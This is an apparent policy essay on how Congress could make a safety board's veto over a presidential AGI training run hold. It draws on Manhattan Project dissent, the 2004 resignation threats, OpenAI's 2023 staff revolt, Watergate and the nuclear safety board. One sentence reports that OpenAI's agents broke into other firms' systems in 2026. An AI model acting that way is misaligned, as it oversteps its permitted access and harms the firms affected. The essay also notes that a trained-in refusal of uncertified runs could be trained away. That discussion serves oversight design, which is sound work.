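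A key holder's temporary absence would only delay a licence, but losing key shares could be permanent. If the project divided a decryption key among five holders and required four, losing two shares would make the model unusable forever. Backup shares reduce this risk but give thieves more to steal. Chips that had lost contact with their licence holders would also need a recovery procedure, which the president's staff could try to use to override a veto.

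Allied holders could use their share for purposes unrelated to safety. A government might agree to sign only in return for lower tariffs or access to the finished model. A treaty that allowed refusals solely on safety grounds would be hard to enforce because any government could cite a safety concern. Well-meaning allies can also complicate American diplomacy. In October 1962 Prime Minister Harold Macmillan offered to immobilise the Thors under United Nations supervision to help end the Cuban crisis. Kennedy did not want European bases brought into the bargaining, and the British ambassador reported that the president was "not happy" with the idea. Requiring signatures from any five of eight allies, rather than from a particular one, would weaken any single government's leverage.

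A rival state that wanted to stop the American project would only have to bribe, threaten or kill enough holders to block a licence, which is three people if the threshold is five of seven. The holders would need guards, secure communications and deputies, and their governments might have to keep their names secret, which would make it harder for the public to know whether they were independent.

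The licensing system would be the most valuable target for an attacker. If it covered only the national project's chips, disabling it would stop only that project, but a president could train the model on commercial chips instead. Extending it to every advanced chip would close that gap, but hospitals, banks and the armed forces would then depend on the same licences. A successful attack during a war could shut down their AI systems along with the project.

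## Scientists and officials who refused or resigned

A president who got past the lock on the chips would still need engineers to prepare the data, start the run and fix it when machines fail. If enough of them refused, the run would stop without a vote or a court order. American scientists and officials have refused to take part in government programmes, or protested against them, since the Second World War, usually without success. But in 2004, threats to resign preceded a change to a secret surveillance programme. OpenAI's staff also prevailed in 2023, but against the board that was supposed to keep the company to its mission of safe AI.

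### Dissent inside the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up its bomb program, and Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds.

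Rotblat's colleagues never heard why he left. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that security officers had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He proved that agents had invented conversations in it, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to explain his departure. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The first bomb test took place less than seven months after he left.

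Some of the scientists who stayed had also joined out of fear of Germany. The reason they gave Rotblat most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. An engineer who has spent two years preparing a training run will also want to see what the model can do.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were better organised but acted too late. On 1 June 1945 the committee advising on the bomb recommended using it on Japan without warning. Ten days later seven scientists led by James Franck proposed demonstrating it in an uninhabited place first. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts how Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was away. Nobody knows whether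 Stimson read it.

Leo Szilard, another of the seven, then drafted a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb at all in that phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures in Chicago (Szilard, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*), and he softened it to win more. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), accepted that the bomb might be necessary if Japan refused published surrender terms. It was dated 17 July, the day after the first test, and had 70 signatures, including his own.

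Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels and did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) adds that secrecy had already limited how many people could sign, since many workers did not know they were making a bomb. At Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, the army stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that a usable weapon existed.

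The signers did not threaten to stop work, and by July such a threat would have been weak because the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its part. The signers still faced consequences for signing. Undated lists in the government's files classify them as "Important" or "Not Important", and many later failed to get the clearances they needed for weapons work.

### Refusing the hydrogen bomb

The largest withdrawal of labour from the American weapons programme came in 1946, when scientists left Los Alamos to return to teaching and open research, not in protest. The laboratory's theoretical division fell from more than 30 scientists to eight, according to Bethe (1982), in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*. The laboratory was very weak for a time, but the scientists had made no demands, so the government had nothing to concede. Many of them became willing to return, at least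 part-time, after the Soviet Union rejected international control of atomic energy.

Hans Bethe had led the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos during the war. When Edward Teller asked him in October 1949 to come back and work on the hydrogen bomb, he declined. He joined the following summer, after the Korean War had begun, hoping to prove that neither side could build the weapon. The Teller–Ulam design of 1951 ended that hope. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hans A. Bethe* quotes him as saying he carried on because the Russians could now build one too. A refusal based on conscience may therefore weaken in an emergency, just when a president is most likely to override a safety board.

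A longer refusal probably would not have delayed the hydrogen bomb. Bethe said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that extra people could not have sped up the work in 1950, because nobody had a sound design. Fewer people might not have slowed it much either. Once the design existed, the laboratory could do without even Teller. He left in the autumn of 1951 after quarrelling with its managers over staff and the test date, and the Mike test went ahead on schedule a year later.

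Bethe also had few allies. He visited Los Alamos around April 1950 to defend the advisers' 1949 report and met "almost universal hostility". The laboratory's theoretical division grew from 22 scientists to 35 that year.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had chaired those advisers, suffered the worst consequences. The government suspended his security clearance in December 1953. The following June, the Atomic Energy Commission, by then led by his old opponent Lewis Strauss, voted four to one not to restore it, one day before his consulting contract expired. Most of the charges concerned old communist associations, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The majority said they had based the decision on his character and associations, not his policy advice. Younger scientists could easily have concluded that advising against a weapon was dangerous. The energy secretary cancelled the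 decision in 2022, more than half a century after Oppenheimer's death.

### The resignations that nearly happened in 2004

George W. Bush's secret surveillance programme depended on orders that he renewed every month or two. By custom, the attorney general signed each one to confirm that it was lawful. In early March 2004, Justice Department lawyers concluded that they could not defend parts of the programme. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care, so the decision fell to his deputy, James Comey, who refused to sign. On the evening of 10 March, two of Bush's aides went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft instead, and he told them Comey held the attorney general's powers. The next morning, Bush renewed the programme with the signature of his White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales.

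No statute required the attorney general's signature, so the certification requirement was bypassed less than a day after the refusal to sign. The threat of resignations lasted longer. Comey drafted a resignation letter and later named eight other officials he believed were ready to resign, as the Justice Department's inspector general recorded in *2009 Joint IG Report on the PSP* (2009). One of the eight, Daniel Levin, gave Comey a signed resignation to use as he thought best. Another, FBI director Robert Mueller, wrote at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 March that he was withdrawing the FBI from the programme and would have to resign if Bush ordered it to continue without further legal advice.

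Bush spoke to Comey and Mueller separately that morning. He complained to Comey that he was hearing about the problem at the last minute, told Mueller he did not want him to resign, and asked for a legal solution. On 17 March he agreed to change the programme. Gonzales later denied that the threatened resignations were the reason. The timing makes that hard to believe, although Bush may also have been persuaded by a legal argument that his staff had kept from him.

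The surveillance could have continued without these officials, since Michael Hayden, the director of the National Security Agency, was willing to proceed without the department's approval. But Bush could not quickly replace the FBI director and much of the Justice Department's leadership in an election year. Secrecy, which had hurt Szilard, helped those threatening to resign. Some officials feared that mass resignations would cause a panic and expose the programme, so the threat mattered even without a leak.

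Comey's group won a limited change, but most of the programme continued in secret. The government stopped the bulk collection of internet message records, then resumed it in July 2004 after a judge approved a new legal basis. The group had objected that the collection was illegal, and the court's approval answered that objection. If engineers refused to work on a run because it was uncertified, a newly appointed board could likewise answer their objection by issuing the certificate.

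### How OpenAI's staff defeated its board

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the remaining directors resigned (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). The signatories said they might join a new Microsoft subsidiary (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). Altman returned five days after his removal (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*), and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

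The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but could not run a company without staff. It had also given the employees little reason to support it. Its brief public statement in 2023 contained no examples of the conduct it objected to. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified at a trial in 2026 that the board had acted because of a pattern that included Altman's lack of candour and his resistance to oversight (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026)). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted for the dismissal and then signed the letter. He testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

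The dispute was about Altman, not a dangerous model, so it does not show how the staff would have reacted to a safety veto. It does suggest a seventh route around the example board: if most of the engineers want the run to go ahead, they can threaten to leave, and a president can blame the board for wrecking the project. The board should therefore explain every refusal to the technical staff in enough detail for them to judge it, and include the test results that worried its members.

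### Why some refusals worked

The share of capable people who refuse matters more than the number. If *n* people can do the work and *r* are enough, stopping it takes *n* − *r* + 1 refusals. If the example run needs 40 engineers and 200 could do the work, it could continue after 160 refusals but not after 161. Rotblat was one of thousands at his laboratory. OpenAI's signers were 97% of the staff, and few projects could continue after losing that share.

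A smaller number of refusals can stop a project when only a few people understand some essential step. People can also be hard to replace because of their authority. Bush needed an FBI director whom the public trusted, and could not have found another overnight. In 1973, by contrast, Richard Nixon accepted two resignations at the Justice Department and found a third official to carry out his order.

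Even 161 willing engineers may do nothing if each fears being the only one. OpenAI's employees could see the signatures accumulate, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Levin's letter suggests a way for engineers to act without either advantage. They could leave signed refusals with someone they trust, to take effect only when 161 have signed, so no early signer is exposed alone.

Scientists would have to refuse or threaten to resign before the run starts. Franck's report arrived after the committee had decided, and a refusal halfway through a 36-hour run might also be too late, because the data, software and instructions could already be in place. The threat also has to reach someone who cares about it. Bush heard the threat in person and OpenAI's directors read about it in the newspapers, but Szilard's petition stayed in a file.

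### Can the government make an engineer work?

A civilian can normally quit. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and American courts do not order people to perform personal services under a contract. The Defense Production Act also excludes employment contracts. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that a military draft is not involuntary servitude, and in 1950 Congress created a special draft for doctors and dentists. Congress could create a similar draft for AI engineers. A president could not do so alone, because the general power to draft people lapsed in 1973.

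Military engineers are less free than civilians to refuse or resign. At least two signers of Szilard's petition were soldiers in the army's technical detachment, and they could not have left as Rotblat did. A soldier has no duty to obey an order to start a run that a statute forbids, but one who refuses and is wrong about the law can be court-martialed. Congress should therefore keep the project's key technical posts civilian.

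Refusal works best when people refuse together, but the law treats group refusal more harshly than individual refusal. Striking is a crime for federal employees. In August 1981 about 13,000 air traffic controllers went on strike, and Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors and military controllers kept much of the traffic moving, although rebuilding the workforce took years. Government engineers who jointly refused to run an uncertified model could also be charged with striking.

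A contractor's employees may strike, but a court can halt the strike for up to 80 days under the Taft–Hartley Act. Under the same act, workers who stop in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace are not on strike. Courts require objective evidence of the danger, and the rule, written for mines and factories, is hard to apply to a model that might threaten the whole world. The safety statute should state that refusing to work on an uncertified run, alone or in a group, is not a strike.

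### Secrecy, clearances and whistleblowers

People who resign from a secret project usually remain bound by secrecy agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review, even though the government did not argue that the book contained secrets. Officials can also censor scientists who hold no official post. In 1950 they burned 3,000 copies of an issue of *Scientific American* because of Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb.

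Managers can punish an employee by revoking a security clearance, which draws less attention than dismissal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals cannot review the reasons for denying a clearance. Gonzales cited the same case to Comey in March 2004 to support the president's control over who learns the nation's secrets. Later rules forbid agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing, but the outside reviewers, a panel of inspectors general, can only recommend that an agency reverse its decision.

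Federal whistleblower law would give an engineer on the example project some protection. It covers most civil servants who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, so a statutory ban on uncertified runs would make refusal safer than an internal policy could. It also protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", provided they disclose classified information only to authorised recipients.

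The gaps are serious, however:

- The main statute excludes the intelligence agencies, which have weaker rules of their own. A president may also exclude any unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence, and might try to describe the AGI project that way.
- A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% may not be able to show a "specific" danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.
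- The official who investigates reprisals against federal employees serves at the president's mercy. Donald Trump dismissed the holder of that office, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025.
- California passed a law in 2025 that protects safety staff at leading AI companies, but a state cannot regulate a federal project.

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a dissent channel for technical staff. It would have to settle each complaint, not just record it. A representative could speak for the complainant to preserve anonymity, but in a team of ten the complaint itself might reveal who made it. The State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971, and its record is not encouraging. When about 1,000 diplomats used it in January 2017 to oppose Trump's travel ban, the White House spokesman said they could "get with the program or they can go". In the AGI project, the final decision on a complaint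 should rest with the example board, which can refuse a certificate.

### Staff leverage in 2026

AI company employees have organised on a larger scale than Szilard did. Early in 2026, nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were then reportedly negotiating over the terms that Anthropic had rejected. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)), asking the government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. By the next day more than 1,200 had signed, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

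Neither letter included a threat to stop work. The July letter was hardly dissent, since Anthropic's chief executive signed it and OpenAI issued a supportive statement (reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Its signers also appealed to the same government that would run a national project. OpenAI's managers did pause model training that month after the company's agents broke into other firms' systems (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)), but they made that decision themselves, and no president was ordering them to continue.

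Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that by November many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. A president could keep the first group working by promising more safety research, and might then have enough engineers to continue.

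Meanwhile, AI is reducing the number that a president needs. It now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November 2026 that the best public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length was doubling every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply it by ten in a year. For a project with 200 capable engineers, the arithmetic changes quickly:

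| Engineers the run needs | Refusals needed to stop it | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 81 | 40.5% |
| 40 | 161 | 80.5% |
| 10 | 191 | 95.5% |

Evidence also suggests that people remain necessary. Google DeepMind said in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Models are weaker at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

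These figures are less reassuring than they seem. The 88% is a share of code changes, not of people, and one engineer can steer many agents. A president who wants a larger version of an existing model may also need little research judgement. Staff probably still have real leverage over a training run that requires new methods, but much less over one that repeats existing methods with more chips.

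With ten people in charge of a run, each would matter more than any engineer does now, because losing two or three might halt it. But ten loyal engineers are far easier to find than 120. The agents would not resign, but their developers could train them to refuse any run without a certificate. Someone with access to the weights could then train the refusal away or switch to another model.

Congress could slow this loss of leverage by requiring a minimum number of civilian engineers, say 40, to approve the start of each covered run in person, even if little work remains for them. The statute should require that they come from several teams and that each can see the board's decision before approving. A president could still fill the posts with supporters, but would have to find 40 who were qualified, and any of them could later tell Congress what they had approved.

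## The Watergate prosecutor's dismissal and the value of a veto that can be overridden

In October 1973, two senior officials lost their posts because they refused to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor, and a third then dismissed him on Richard Nixon's orders. Nixon still had to give up the evidence the prosecutor wanted, and he resigned within ten months. A safety veto that a president can override may still be worth having if overriding it does the president enough damage.

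### Nixon dismisses Archibald Cox

In June 1972 burglars working for Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in Washington's Watergate building. The next spring, senators insisted on an independent prosecutor before they would confirm Elliot Richardson as attorney general. Richardson chose Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor, and promised the Senate to respect his independence. Under a Justice Department regulation, Cox could be removed only for "extraordinary improprieties on his part", but Congress passed no law to protect him.

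In July 1973 a former aide revealed that Nixon had secretly taped his own conversations. Cox demanded nine of the recordings. A judge ordered Nixon to hand them over, and an appeals court upheld the order on 12 October. The crisis came a week later:

1. On Friday 19 October Nixon let the time for a further appeal run out. He offered written summaries, which a senator would check against the tapes, and told Cox to ask for no more recordings.
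2. On Saturday afternoon Cox explained on television why he could not accept.
3. Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss Cox, and Richardson resigned.
4. The deputy attorney general, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. He wrote a letter of resignation, though the White House announced that it had discharged him.
5. Robert Bork, the next in line, became acting attorney general and signed Cox's dismissal that evening.
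6. On Tuesday Bork revoked the regulation and so abolished the prosecutor's office.

Hundreds of thousands of telegrams reached Washington. On Tuesday, members of the House introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon, and his lawyer told the judge that the president would hand over the tapes Cox had been fired for demanding. Bork then replaced Cox with Leon Jaworski, a Texas lawyer, who took office on 5 November. The regulation governing Jaworski's position copied the old one but added that Nixon could not remove him, even for an extraordinary impropriety, without a "consensus" of named congressional leaders.

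On 14 November Judge Gesell (1973), in *Nader v. Bork*, ruled that the dismissal had been illegal. The regulation had the force of law, and the government admitted that Cox had done nothing improper. Gesell called the regulation's brief revocation "simply a ruse" to get rid of Cox. The promises to the Senate had no legal effect. Gesell did not reinstate Cox, who had not asked for his job back and was returning to Harvard. An appeals court later set the ruling aside as moot. The campaigner Ralph Nader had no standing, but Gesell let three members of Congress pursue the case. They would probably lack standing today under *Raines v. Byrd*.

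Jaworski went further than Cox had, demanding 64 more recordings, and on 24 July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for him. The Court relied partly on the regulation, which the administration could have revoked but had left in force. One of the tapes showed that six days after the burglary Nixon had approved a plan to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation. Nixon released the tape on 5 August and left office on 9 August.

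The override failed because Nixon needed to keep the evidence hidden, and the tapes and the court order still existed after Cox was fired. A president who overrides a veto to get an AI model would have what he wanted as soon as training ended. In 1973, Nixon retreated on day 3, a new prosecutor took office on day 16 and Gesell ruled on day 25. All three events would fall within a 60-day training run, but a 36-hour run would finish before any of them. Nixon also faced a Congress controlled by the other party, and Cox had made his case on television hours before he lost his job. A board inside a secret project might have no such audience.

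### A nuclear board that can only advise

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has never had the power to stop anything. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a history written for the board, describes the argument over its creation. The Energy Department and its predecessors had run the nuclear weapons plants since the Second World War without independent safety oversight. Hearings in the 1980s revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked from a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio. Representative Norman Dicks proposed an official who could suspend operations, and supporters of strong oversight warned against creating another "toothless tiger". Others feared that strict regulation would amount to "unilateral disarmament". In 1988 Congress settled on a board of experts whose advice the energy secretary could reject only by following a set procedure.

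The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the main steps:

1. The board sends the secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It publishes the final recommendation. The secretary then has 45 days, or up to 90 if the board agrees, to accept or reject it in writing.
3. If the secretary rejects any part, the board either reaffirms the recommendation or revises it.
4. The secretary has another 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to six committees of Congress.

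If a threat is imminent or severe, the president decides and must promptly give the committees reasons. The published versions omit classified information.

By 2009 the board had issued 50 sets of recommendations containing 227 specific ones, according to DNFSB's *Recommendations*, and Offenhauer found that secretaries had accepted every set. This is a better record than most advisers have, but the board may have asked only for what a secretary would grant, and accepting advice is easier than carrying it out. Department of Energy records list four recommendations still open in September 2019. Two of them dated from 2012, although by law the department should normally finish the work within a year of sending the board its plan.

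That month the department rejected the board's recommendation to protect workers at its tritium plant in South Carolina from fires and explosions, as Leone (2019) reported in *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety*. Still, in 2023 the board demanded a yearly report on the plant's safety improvements.

The procedure can also be slow. The board issued a recommendation on nuclear safety rules in February 2020 and reaffirmed a revised version in June 2021. The Department of Energy (2021) sent Congress the secretary's final decision that October, 20 months after the original recommendation.

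### How the department stopped answering

The nuclear board caused some of its own trouble. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) cites two outside reviews from 2018 that blamed the agency's decline on a divided and dysfunctional membership. The board later ran short of members. It last had all five in 2017, and it fell below its quorum of three in October 2023 and again in January 2025. Since October 2025 its only member has been Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). After a year without a quorum, the board can no longer hold hearings or issue formal recommendations, so the secretary has no new ones to answer. It issued its last recommendation in January 2024.

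This happened without a president having to dismiss anyone. The White House has not nominated enough members, according to *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for stronger oversight. Work can continue while an advisory board has empty seats, which it could not do under a certification gate.

The board has also lost access to information. In July 2025 its acting chairman told Congress that the department had not denied the board any information in the previous six months (Summers, 2025). A year later Lee (2026) reported eight explicit denials in six months and called the board's difficulties "the most significant in its history". The department had shut the board's staff out of a regular safety call and blacked out parts of reports from its Nevada site. At a plant in Texas, the board could not review the electrical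 testers that help protect nuclear explosives from stray current.

In April Lee had asked the secretary to either grant or formally refuse the overdue requests by 30 May. The secretary did not reply. The law requires the secretary to refuse openly and give reasons, but an official can avoid doing both by not answering.

An earlier dispute ended better for the board. In 2018, after the department adopted a policy limiting access, board members questioned its officials at a public hearing (Insurance Journal, 2018). Congress changed the law the following year to require "prompt and unfettered access". In 2026 the board lacked the quorum to hold a hearing. It had also stopped posting its weekly and monthly site reports while it and the department worked out which information was sensitive (Exchange Monitor, *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*).

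Lee's letter still alerted others to the problem. Senator Patty Murray defended the board's access to nuclear sites, in comments that the campaign group SRS Watch reposted. On 23 November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported the Nevada denials to local readers. By then, more than four months after the letter, the board still did not have full access.

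Meanwhile, the department revised 46 directives for its laboratories and weapons plants in August and cancelled four others. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asks the department's inspector general whether the changes weakened safety protections and how much contractors influenced them.

### What friction can do

Even a weak check can delay a project, but the nuclear board's procedure does not do so by itself, because a plant may keep operating while the secretary considers the board's advice. To create a delay in an AGI project, Congress would have to forbid a training run during the period allowed for a reply.

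A check can also force a named person to make the decision. Only the attorney general could dismiss Cox under the rules, so Nixon needed a signature from the Justice Department, and three officials had to choose in one evening whether to give it. Bork wrote in his letter that he was acting "as instructed by the President", which recorded Nixon's responsibility along with his own. The formal rule on removal also helped later, because Bork's lawyers could not claim that Cox had committed an impropriety. Gesell therefore had no facts to settle and ruled within weeks.

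Alone, neither Cox nor the nuclear board could defeat a president, but both could alert people with more power. Judges and members of Congress finished what Cox had started. In 2004 a refusal to certify a surveillance programme mattered mainly because officials threatened to resign over it.

Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure, because an official who drops a weak proposal to avoid defending it in public leaves no record of doing so. The secretaries never refused the board before 2009. That might be because none of them wanted to publish a poor excuse, or because the board was too cautious to ask for anything they would refuse.

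Congress could give the example board a similar procedure to supplement its certificate. Before ordering a run that the board had refused, the president would have to sign a reply to each of the board's reasons and publish an unclassified version. The statute should treat silence as acceptance of the refusal, which would close the gap the energy secretary used in 2026. It should also state that a reply, like the notice to Congress, does not make the run lawful.

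### When an override is worth it to a president

A simple model helps show how much friction matters. Let *G* be the gain a president expects from going ahead instead of accepting the board's refusal. Let *C* be the political and legal damage from the override, and *D* the value lost through the delay it causes. The president overrides if *G* > *C* + *D*.

The numbers below are in arbitrary points. In both cases the president thinks the run has a 20% chance of producing an important advantage, the override takes eight weeks, and each week of delay removes 5% of the expected gain. Under ordinary pressure the advantage is worth 100 points. In a race that the president believes the country could lose, it is worth 500, and the override does less political damage because more voters accept that there is an emergency.

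| | Ordinary pressure | Believed race |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain (*G*) | 20 | 100 |
| Political and legal cost (*C*) | 25 | 15 |
| Cost of eight weeks' delay (*D*) | 8 | 40 |
| Gain minus both costs | −13 | +45 |
| Decision | Accept the refusal | Override |

Congress and the public would have to raise the political and legal penalty from 15 points to at least 60 for it alone to deter the president in the race. A 17-week delay could have the same effect, because it would subtract 85 points. A penalty that looks heavy in ordinary times is small beside what a president believes is at stake in a race, but each week of delay takes the same share of the gain in both cases. Christopher Hanson's seat on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stayed empty for almost 25 weeks, and a delay that long would remove the whole gain in either column, provided the president had no faster route.

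The board can also change the president's mind about the gain. Suppose its evidence convinces the president that the run carries a 2% chance of a disaster worth 5,000 points. The expected loss of 100 points would cancel the entire gain in the race. Good evidence could achieve more than a large penalty, but only if the president believes it.

The model counts harm to the public only to the extent that the president cares about it. It assumes that presidents can predict how much an override will hurt them politically, which Nixon failed to do. It also doesn't account for term limits, though a president who cannot run for re-election may care less about public anger. Finally, it treats each override as a separate decision, although a successful one could make the next more likely by showing that a president can do it without being punished.

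### Secrecy and false assurance

A veto that deters the president from overriding it openly may encourage a hidden override. Suppose that, in the model, the president under ordinary pressure can hide the run, avoid all delay and lose the 25 points only if someone discovers it. With a 30% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 7.5 points against a gain of 20.

Hiding the run stays worthwhile until the chance of discovery reaches 80%. If concealment doubled the penalty to 50 points, the threshold would fall to 40%. Congress can impose heavier penalties for concealment and make discovery more likely through public triggers and reporting duties. This only partly answers the objection, because a run on computers that an intelligence agency already owns might still have a less than 40% chance of being discovered.

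An overridable veto may also give false assurance. Voters and foreign governments could hear that an independent board reviews every run and assume the board can stop one. Engineers might take more risks because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. For example, an independent safety board still officially oversees America's nuclear weapons plants, but it has one member and cannot make a formal recommendation.

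Congress could reduce the confusion by requiring the example board to publish a short monthly notice listing the number of members in office, certificates refused, overrides and unanswered requests for information. Such publications can also disappear, as when the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons testing reports in August 2026 and critics warned of costly mistakes (Terrill 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The statute should therefore require publication and assign that duty to someone outside the project.

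A weak veto may also take the place of a strong one, and publishing the numbers does not address that risk. Legislators who have created a board can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem. In 1988 Congress chose an advisory board over an official who could suspend operations, and almost four decades later the board still cannot order a weapons plant to stop. But Congress might have passed nothing if supporters had refused to compromise, and the department did accept 20 years of recommendations.

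### Losing a lead

A veto can erode the country's lead through delay even when the president overrides it. Suppose the United States is 30 weeks ahead of its closest rival and every override takes eight weeks. Four overrides would use up the lead, and the country would still have trained all four models without a certificate.

A ten-day deadline for the president's reply would waste much less of the lead, but it would set the president in the race back by only about seven points, too little to change the decision. Congress cannot avoid this trade-off, because a longer delay deters the president more but also uses up more of the lead.

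How the project uses the time also matters. Safety teams could run the tests the board wanted during the eight weeks, which would better inform the next decision. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to remain free to abandon rapid AGI development if they find compelling evidence that they cannot do it safely, and eight weeks might be long enough for that evidence to appear. If the teams just wait for lawyers, the objection still holds.

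### The democratic case for override

Overriding a safety board might sometimes be right. Unlike the president, its members are not elected. They would be blamed for a disaster they had approved but very little for delaying a medicine or a defence, so they have a reason to refuse too often. A company that hoped to slow the government's project might win influence over them. They might also be wrong, or unable to work together, as the nuclear board's members were in 2018. The public would then need somebody with the authority to overrule them.

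But an election does not settle every dispute in the president's favour. Nixon had Cox dismissed to protect himself, less than a year after winning 49 of the 50 states. Congress is elected too, and it would have created the board's veto by statute. A president with a good case could ask both houses to authorise the run. If the board published its reasons and the president published a reply, outside scientists could help legislators judge which was mistaken.

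This answer works less well if Congress is deadlocked or too slow. A mistaken refusal would then stand until members changed their minds or voters replaced them. Supporters of the veto can reply that an overcautious board mostly causes delay, whereas no election can undo a catastrophic training run. But a president who fears a hostile rival will say the same of the rival's victory. Adopting the model would not settle that disagreement, because it depends on how likely each disaster is, and experts disagree about those odds.
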